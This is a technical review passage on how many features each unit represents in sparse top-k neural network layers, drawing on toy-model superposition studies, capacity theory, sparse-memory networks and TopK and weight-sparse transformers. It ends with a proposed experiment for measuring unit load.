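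Small networks do learn such codes when the task requires them. *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) describes a ReLU network trained on sets of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. The network had to give equal probability to the tokens in the set and none to the rest. It assigned each token a sparse binary code, took the union of the codes for the tokens in the set, and gave higher probability to tokens whose codes lay inside that union. In its rare failures, the code of a token outside the set also lay inside the union, and that token received about the same probability as the tokens in the set. A token whose code had one unit outside the union received much less.

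In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, a network with 50 hidden units had to output the positive part of each of 100 features. One version used five to seven units for each feature. To test whether these units identified the feature, the study took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on the units of another feature that used the same number of units. In every case, the network's strongest output was then the second feature.

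Both networks had more features than units, few features present at a time, and no limit on the number of active units. A top-k layer does have such a limit, and it may be smaller than the number of features present. Templeton and colleagues report that their autoencoders had fewer than 300 units active per token on average. If even 100 features were present in a layer limited to 64 active units, there would be too few units for one per feature, let alone several.

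The best code weight can also change with the data. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks with five hidden units on ten features in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When features were often present, some units were monosemantic. When each feature was present with a probability of 5% to 8%, the network represented eight features and all five units were polysemantic. At 4% or less, the network represented each feature with a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so using each pair once gives every unit a load of four. Whether a layer uses one unit per feature or several therefore depends on how many features are present at once and how many it has to represent in total.

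### Independent random patterns

Random codes are a reasonable model if the features are independent. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* tested this by replacing the learned codes with artificial ones. Each artificial network had only three adjustable numbers: one weight for the units in a feature's code, another for all other units, and a scale for the output. The table gives each artificial network's error as a multiple of the trained network's error. The networks in the last four rows use five units per feature.

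| Code | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Learned code | 1.13 |
| Random code | 1.90 |
| Every unit with the same load | 1.67 |
| Random code, rearranged to reduce overlaps | 1.36 |
| Same load, rearranged to reduce overlaps | 1.12 |

The exact choice of units mattered little compared with spreading the load and avoiding large overlaps, and the trained network did both. Each of its units served 10 to 12 features, whereas with random codes of the same size, the number of features per unit would have a standard deviation of about three. Training therefore found more regular codes than the random ones in Willshaw's analysis.

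The features in that experiment were independent by construction, but features of real data are not. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that a sparse autoencoder mixes features in its units when those features often occur together and the autoencoder has to reconstruct its input with little activity. The features don't have to be correlated for this to happen, since two independent features that are each present in 90% of inputs occur together in 81%. If one unit responds to both, only one unit has to be active instead of two.

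A small budget of active units limits how many units each feature can have, but it also favors merging features that occur together. This weakens the idea that a small budget protects monosemantic units. Overlapping codes also save active units. If one feature uses units 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another uses units 1, 2, 3 and 5, they need only five active units when both are present, compared with eight for separate codes.

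Features that rarely occur together can also share units, because they seldom interfere with each other. Dependence between features can raise or lower the load, and it changes which features share a unit. Features that share a unit should have nothing in common if codes are random, but should often occur together if the sharing comes from merging.

### How features compete for capacity

The last premise concerns what training does with the available capacity. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, calculated how a network should divide it among features of unequal importance. If $u_i$ is the direction of feature i, they define the capacity of that feature as

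$$C_i = \frac{(u_i \cdot u_i)^2}{\sum_j (u_i \cdot u_j)^2}.$$

Scherlis and colleagues use "capacity" in another sense, to mean the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. It equals 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all others and falls towards 0 as other directions overlap with it. They prove that the capacities of all features in a layer of n units add up to at most n.

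When capacity is allocated optimally, all features with a fraction of a dimension would gain equally from a little more capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if it would gain more than this even when it already has one, and gets no capacity if it would gain less even when it has none.

To get exact results, Scherlis and colleagues used a network whose units square their inputs. Its target is the sum of $v_i x_i^2$ over independent features with values $x_i$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature i, and training minimises the squared error. The result depends on the kurtosis κ, the average of $x_i^4$ when the values have mean 0 and variance 1. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually absent. For κ above 3, the best allocation is

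$$C_i = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{\kappa-3},$$

replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it exceeds 1. The constant λ makes the capacities add up to n. A feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is at least λ, and nothing if its importance is below 2λ/(κ − 1). Features in between share dimensions. For κ below 3, no features share, so the n most important get a dimension each and the network drops the rest.

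Suppose each feature is present with probability p, and its value when present is drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero. Its kurtosis is then 9/(5p), so features share dimensions only if p is below 0.6. If p is 0.02, the kurtosis is 90, and six equally important features in three dimensions get half a dimension each. If one feature becomes 2.4 times as important as the others, it gets a whole dimension. The network drops that feature if its importance instead falls below 3.7% of theirs.

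Shi and colleagues give a simpler example of why rare features favour sharing. Suppose two independent features, each present with probability p, have to fit into one number. Representing only one of them causes an error with probability p. If instead the first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, a reader makes mistakes only when both features are present and cancel. This happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so sharing causes 2p² errors per input on average. At p = 0.01, that is 0.0002 errors per input, compared with 0.01 for dropping a feature.

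In the quadratic model, the best allocation always uses all n dimensions, and below the threshold it does so without features sharing any of them. A network can therefore use its full capacity, in this sense, by representing n features separately and ignoring the others.

The capacities also do not determine the unit load. Six features with half a dimension each can form three pairs, each sharing one unit in opposite directions, so that every unit has a load of two. Their directions can also spread over all three dimensions, so that each unit responds to every feature and has a load of six. Scherlis and colleagues found the second kind of arrangement in their model, whereas the networks of Elhage and colleagues often formed small separate groups. Rotating all the directions together changes the loads but leaves every $C_i$ the same.

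### Capacity as an upper bound

A capacity result gives the most that a memory can store using a given kind of code. Whether training finds a code that reaches this limit depends on the error it minimises, its starting point and the data.

Later work has limited how far the allocation formula applies. Shi and colleagues point out that $C_i$ is what Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality, and that it doesn't specify how accurately a reader can recover a feature. They also note that the kurtosis threshold depends on independent features and the quadratic model.

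*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a case where the threshold fails. Its 100 features were equally important and each was present with probability 0.02, so their kurtosis was 90. The quadratic model would predict half a dimension for each. But when training minimised the squared error, the network computed 50 features perfectly and dropped the other 50. Minimising the fourth power of the error instead made it represent all 100 about equally well, because the fourth power penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly. The same layer with the same data therefore had a load of either one or about eleven, depending on the training loss.

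Networks that perform equally well can also differ in load. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recover 512 features from a random projection onto 64 dimensions, with eight features present on average. They called a unit monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when the features were shown one at a time.

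Changing the learning rate hardly affected the final error but greatly changed the number of monosemantic units. At the highest learning rate in one set of runs, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit and another five had two. Starting training with offsets near −1 produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested, with about the same error.

About 65 units remained polysemantic in these networks. With the same 512 features, projecting the input onto 32 dimensions instead of 64 left 33 polysemantic units, and projecting it onto 128 left 130. Jermyn and colleagues found that these units mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output. They were shared because the input was compressed, not because the layer had too few units for its features.

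Units can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can assign several features to one unit even when there are enough units for all of them, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. As a rough illustration, if 4,096 features each settled on one of 4,096 units at random, 26% of the units would have two or more features and 37% would have none. Shared units are therefore not enough to show that a layer needed the capacity.

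### Predictions for a top-k layer

Suppose all four premises hold and the features present fill the budget. Each feature then has k/s units, and the mean load is

$$\frac{mw}{n} = \frac{mk}{ns}.$$

The load grows in proportion to m because k is fixed here, unlike in Kanerva's memory, where the best number of active units falls as the memory fills. The table shows the effect of doubling one quantity at a time.

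| Change | Units per feature (w) | Mean unit load |
|---|---|---|
| None (n = 4096, k = 64, m = 40,000, s = 16) | 4 | 39 |
| n doubled | 4 | 20 |
| k doubled | 8 | 78 |
| m doubled | 4 | 78 |
| s doubled | 2 | 20 |

The predictions for n and m require only that the layer represents all the features and keeps w the same. Some evidence supports the prediction for n. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, wider layers had more monosemantic units, and the fraction of units that were monosemantic peaked when there was one unit per feature. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more units reduces interference between features.

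Elhage and colleagues argued that features should share units less when only active units add to the computation a network needs, because several dedicated units then need no more computation than one shared unit. They predicted this for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each input. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction. A top-k layer is only partly comparable, since it limits how many units are active but still computes every unit's value before choosing the k largest.

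Doubling k is the best test of whether training fills the available capacity. With four units per feature, the layer already makes only about one error in 400 inputs. After doubling, the load should stay near 39 if training adds units only when accuracy requires them, and should double if training uses all the active units that k allows.

The prediction for s is harder to test because experiments on small networks have given opposite results. Elhage and colleagues found more sharing when features were rarer. Jermyn and colleagues found that networks were less monosemantic when each input contained more features, with the change beginning at about 16 features per input and almost no monosemantic units left at 128. Their inputs had only 64 dimensions, so when many features were present, the input no longer determined which ones. An experiment on a top-k layer would have to vary s while keeping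 every feature recoverable from the input.

Other results would count against individual premises:

| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The layer needs more features than units | The layer represents every useful feature and still has idle units |
| Each feature uses several units | Silencing one unit removes one feature completely and leaves the others unchanged |
| Features behave like independent random patterns | Features that share a unit occur together far more or less often than chance |
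| Training uses the available capacity | The layer drops useful features while units are idle, or its load stays the same when k doubles |

Any such test needs a reliable way to count the features a unit represents. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a problem with measures used on language models. A unit that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and finance may appear to represent two concepts when it only responds to the word. These predictions are easiest to test on artificial data, where the experimenter knows the features.

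## What trained networks with sparse hidden layers do

Most experiments on trained networks with sparse hidden layers measure properties such as how many image classes or words activate a unit, or how easily people can interpret it. They do not count the features each unit helps represent, because nobody has a full list of the features in real images or text.

### A top-k layer modelled on Kanerva's memory

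Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, built a trainable version of Kanerva's memory. Its single hidden layer is a top-k layer whose units correspond to hard locations. Kanerva fixed their addresses at random, but here training adjusts them. The goal was continual learning, which means learning tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. A top-k layer could help because each training example changes the weights of only the k active units.

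The layer calculates the similarity between each input and every unit's weights. It then subtracts the (k + 1)th largest similarity from all of them and sets negative results to zero. With k = 2 and similarities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the first two units stay on, with values of 0.3 and 0.1. An ordinary top-k layer would keep 0.9 and 0.7. The weights cannot be negative, each unit's weight vector has length 1, and the units have no bias terms, so no unit can stay on simply by having larger weights.

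At the start of training, a few units happen to lie closer to the data than the rest. If only the k closest could learn, many of the others would never become active. Bricken and colleagues therefore start with k equal to the number of units and reduce it in equal steps. With 1,000 units, a target k of 10 and a reduction period of 100 epochs (passes through the training data), k would be 505 after 50 epochs. In one test, omitting the gradual reduction lowered the final accuracy from 63% to 35%.

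The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A separate network first converted each image into 256 numbers. After pretraining on other images, the top-k network trained on the classes two at a time, for 2,000 epochs per pair, and was then tested on all ten together. A network that correctly classifies only images from the last pair scores about 20%.

The network scored 63% with 1,000 hidden units and k = 10, and 70% with k = 1. An ordinary top-k layer scored 29%. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored 67% alone and 83% combined with the new top-k layer. A network that learned all ten classes together scored 93%.

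To see how the units divided up the classes, Bricken and colleagues counted how often each unit was active for each class and calculated the entropy of this distribution. The entropy is zero if a unit responds to only one class. Judging from the figures, they probably used natural logarithms, so the entropy is 2.3 if a unit responds equally to all ten classes. The last column converts each entropy into the number of classes a unit would have to respond to equally to produce it.

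| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | Accuracy | Mean entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, k = 10 | 54% | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Keeps the original values instead of subtracting | 35% | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary top-k | 29% | 1.48 | 4.4 |
| Full design without fixed weight length | 20% | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| ReLU, no limit on active units | 21% | 2.25 | 9.5 |

The full design scored 54% here instead of 63% because these runs used a different training algorithm. The averages weight each unit by how often it is active.

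The load over patterns is high in this layer. With 50,000 training images and k = 10, each unit is active for 500 images on average, but the active units mostly respond to two or three classes. The ordinary top-k layer is less specialised, partly because 55% of its units never become active. The other 450 units produce the same total number of activations, so each is active for about 1,100 images on average.

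However, the number of classes a unit responds to is a poor guide to the number of features it detects. A unit that detects only blue backgrounds would respond to both aeroplanes and ships, and a unit active only for horses could respond to two unrelated things in pictures of horses. When Bricken and colleagues trained the network directly on pixels, the weights of some units looked like a frog, a deer or a horse. The three images that most strongly activated one frog-like unit were similar pictures of frogs, so this unit seems to have merged related images, as hard locations do when the data form tight clusters.

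The experiment is relevant to whether training uses the available capacity, but it does not test the premise that features outnumber units. There were only ten classes, so each could have had 100 units of its own, and nobody counted the finer features that the layer might represent.

In separate tests, Bricken and colleagues trained the image-processing network and the top-k layer together on all of CIFAR-10. The combination matched a ReLU network only when k was at least 250, whether the layer had 1,000 or 10,000 units. On the larger ImageNet, even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were too few. These results are consistent with k limiting how many features the layer could represent at once, although many units in these networks were also permanently inactive.

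### Sharing when there are units to spare

A network may share units even when it has more than enough of them. Lecomte and colleagues showed that random starting weights can cause this. Newgas's networks also shared units when every AND could have had its own. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* gives a smaller example, in which the codes are visible in the weights.

The network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the output had to be 1 if both inputs of any pair were on. Eight hidden units would have been enough, each computing the AND of one pair. Training instead gave each pair a code of several units. Three of the codes were:

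| Pair of inputs | Hidden units in the code |
|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Unit 6 belongs to all three codes, and unit 4 responds to four of the eight pairs. These three codes alone use nine different units, more than enough to give each of the eight pairs its own unit.

The codes still let the network distinguish a real pair from two unrelated inputs. Inputs 3 and 11 are a pair, and both feed all six units of their code. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs whose codes share only units 0 and 4, so together these inputs produce a much weaker signal. Other hidden units have negative weights to the output and help cancel that signal. One of them, unit 3, responds when inputs 3 and 4 are on, but the effects of inputs 3 and 11 on it are opposite and largely cancel.

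Here each feature has several units even though there are no more features than units. The study proposes that this happens because there are far more overlapping solutions than separate ones, so training is more likely to reach an overlapping solution and then stay there. With 16 units, there are about 519 million ways to give each of eight pairs its own unit, and about 10²⁹ ways to give each pair any five units, although many of those five-unit codes would not work.

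This is the study's hypothesis, and the number of solutions does not prove it, because training does not arrive at solutions at random. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, changing only the starting offsets made most units monosemantic with about the same error. The result of training may therefore depend more on which solutions lie near the starting point than on how many there are.

A second experiment trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units on between 2 and 64 clauses (groups of four inputs that had to be on together). Training errors appeared once the number of clauses reached the number of hidden units. One unit per clause could have handled just as many, so the overlapping codes brought no obvious gain in capacity. This counts against the premise that training uses the capacity made available by sharing units, though the networks were tiny and about half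 their units supplied evidence against the clauses.

The experimenters could measure the load directly in these experiments, because they chose the features and could read their codes from the weights. But neither network had a top-k layer. A top-k layer with k = 4 would have ruled out the six-unit code for inputs 3 and 11, and one with k = 1 or 2 might have favoured a unit for each pair.

### Language models whose units compete

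An early attempt to make the units of a language model readable used a softer kind of competition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in a transformer's hidden layers to the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as x · softmax(x), which for unit i is

$$x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

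If four units have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first outputs 3.48 and the others output 0.04 each. If all four inputs are 1, each unit outputs 0.25. A strongly driven unit therefore suppresses the rest, but none of them becomes exactly zero and there is no fixed k.

In blinded tests, people who looked briefly at units in SoLU models found that more of them matched an understandable concept than in ordinary models, and the SoLU models performed about as well. But Elhage and colleagues also found evidence that SoLU made some features easier to see by hiding others. The essay *Interpretability isn't Free* quotes their suspicion that many features not aligned with single units were still essential to the model's performance.

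A layer can hide features by spreading them thinly over many units. Each unit's strongest responses could then belong to one feature while its weak responses helped represent dozens of others, and someone who looked mainly at the strongest responses would call the unit monosemantic. The hidden features are some evidence that the layer represents more features than it has units, but the tests measured how understandable the units looked, not how many features they represented.

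*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. They put a top-k step into every layer of a transformer except the last two and trained models with 8, 16 or 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text. The step keeps 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 units in the vector that one layer passes to the next, which is 6% of the smaller vector and 3% of the larger. As in the network of Bricken and colleagues, the limit takes effect gradually, here over the first fifth of training.

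To measure how specialised a unit was, Takahashi and colleagues added up its activity for each token in the vocabulary and calculated the distribution's entropy. In 24-layer models, the average entropy was between 6 and 7 in the top-k layers, while in ordinary models it was above 9 in the first layers and about 8 to 9 near the output. A second measure, based on how similar in meaning a unit's preferred tokens were, fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. Both measures rose sharply in the final two layers, which had no top-k step.

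With k fixed at 64, units in the 2,048-unit model were more specialised than those in the 1,024-unit model. This agrees with the prediction that doubling n should lower the load. However, the study didn't measure load, and how widely a unit's responses are spread over tokens is only loosely related to it. A unit for the single feature "past tense" would respond to thousands of tokens, whereas a unit for two unrelated names might respond to only two tokens.

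Takahashi and colleagues also increased the activity of single units while the model wrote a story. Raising a unit they labelled "number" filled the text with number words. Raising one labelled "work" produced a story about a power plant and an engine, so it is unclear which sense of "work" the unit represents, or whether it represents several. This kind of test shows that a unit affects a topic but doesn't rule out other roles for the unit.

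The models also lost some ability. The largest model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 9.3 to 11.6. Its accuracy fell from 64% to 33% on the easier set of ARC, a collection of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%, and from 37% to 28% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. Takahashi and colleagues still describe its accuracy as competitive across their benchmarks. In smaller models with eight layers, perplexity rose from 14.7 without a limit to 16.1 with k = 64 and 18.8 with k = 8.

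The loss of ability matters for the premise that training uses the available capacity. A layer can have specialised units because it has learned efficient codes, or because it has dropped many of the features that an ordinary layer would represent with shared units, and entropy can't be used to tell which.

### Transformers with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between units as well as their activity. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. At most points in the network, they also kept only the quarter of the values with the largest absolute values. This left 512 active units in a typical model with vectors of 2,048 units, eight times as many as Takahashi and colleagues allowed.

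They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In the circuit for closing strings, for example, one unit detects that a string has opened, and another distinguishes single from double quotation marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but this task uses only nine, so the other 32 could serve other tasks. When Gao and colleagues examined units from this circuit on all the training data, some were completely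 monosemantic and others were not.

Circuit size indicates how many parts one task uses, so it is closer to the code weight w than to the load, which is how many tasks use one part. With the same number of tasks and units, smaller circuits would also lower the mean load, but 20 tasks are far too few to show what else a unit does. The experiment therefore bears mainly on the premise that each feature uses several units. In the more complex circuits, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little sharing may help the network, or that much wider layers would remove it.

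Making activity sparser improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size at first but eventually worsened it. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse weights let more units be active without the features becoming polysemantic. Sparse weights can therefore discourage sharing as well as a small k can, and making k too small may be counterproductive. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both performance and circuit size. This fits the prediction that more units mean less sharing, but each unit also had fewer connections, so width may not be the only cause.

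*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This too is a measure of how interpretable the parts are, and the paper notes that one weight can belong to many circuits.

Networks that aren't sparse can also have small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 hidden units in ordinary language models were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. Each of those units could still take part in any number of other tasks.

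### How to measure load directly

None of these studies measured how unit load depends on n and k in a top-k hidden layer. An experiment with planted features, which the experimenter chooses in advance, could measure this. A simple design has one input and one output for each of m features, with a top-k layer of n units between them. Each example contains s randomly chosen features, and the network must reproduce its inputs at the outputs. Compressed inputs caused sharing in the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, but they cannot do so here because every feature has its own input. A ReLU after the top-k step allows fewer than k units to be active.

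Showing a feature alone could give a misleading picture of its code in a top-k layer. With no competition, up to k units can stay on, including many that would be off when other features are present. A better test adds the feature to many random sets of s − 1 others. One could count a unit as part of the code if adding the feature raises the unit's chance of being active by at least half. The experimenter should then silence each unit in turn and record which outputs get worse, because a unit may respond to a feature without being needed for it.

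Explaining a change in the mean load also requires recording how many features the layer represents and how many units each feature uses. The experiment should report the distribution of loads as well as the mean.

Suppose the first network has n = 1024, k = 32, m = 4096 and s = 8. The table compares two possible results if the layer represents every feature. In the first, training gives each feature k/s units, which uses all k active units. In the second, training gives each feature the fewest units that keep false alarms below one per hundred inputs. The figures come from the formula for random codes, except in the last row, where each feature can have its own unit.

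| Setting | Mean load if training fills the budget | Mean load if it uses only the units it needs |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 16 | 16 |
| n doubled to 2,048 | 8 | 6 |
| k doubled to 64 | 32 | 16 |
| s halved to 4 | 32 | 12 |
| m doubled to 8,192 | 32 | 32 |
| m reduced to 1,024 | 4 | 1 |

Changing k or s is the best way to separate the two possibilities. Changing m alone would not separate them unless m is small enough for every feature to have its own unit. In the last row, any load above 1 would mean that features share units even though there are enough units for all of them. A third possibility is that the layer gives 1,024 features a unit each and drops the other 3,072. The load would then be 1 in the first network too, but the dropped features would be missing from the output.

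Doubling s to 16 would test what the network does when k is too small. Each feature could then have only two units, and random codes would produce about four false alarms per input.

An experimenter could test whether the learned codes are better than random ones by replacing them with random codes that have the same number of active units and retraining only the output layer. In the first network, random codes with four units each would give loads with a standard deviation of about four, and about 575 pairs of features would share two or more units. The packing bound allows far more than 4,096 codes without any such pair, so finding far fewer than 575 would show that training had spread the codes out. An untrained network would provide a second baseline by showing how much sharing the starting weights already produced.

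Several details from earlier experiments could change the result. Reducing k gradually would help keep units from becoming permanently inactive, and the load should be reported both for all units and for only those in use. Repeating the runs with different starting weights and error measures would show how much the load depends on training. Some runs should also include features that often occur together, to test whether the layer merges them.
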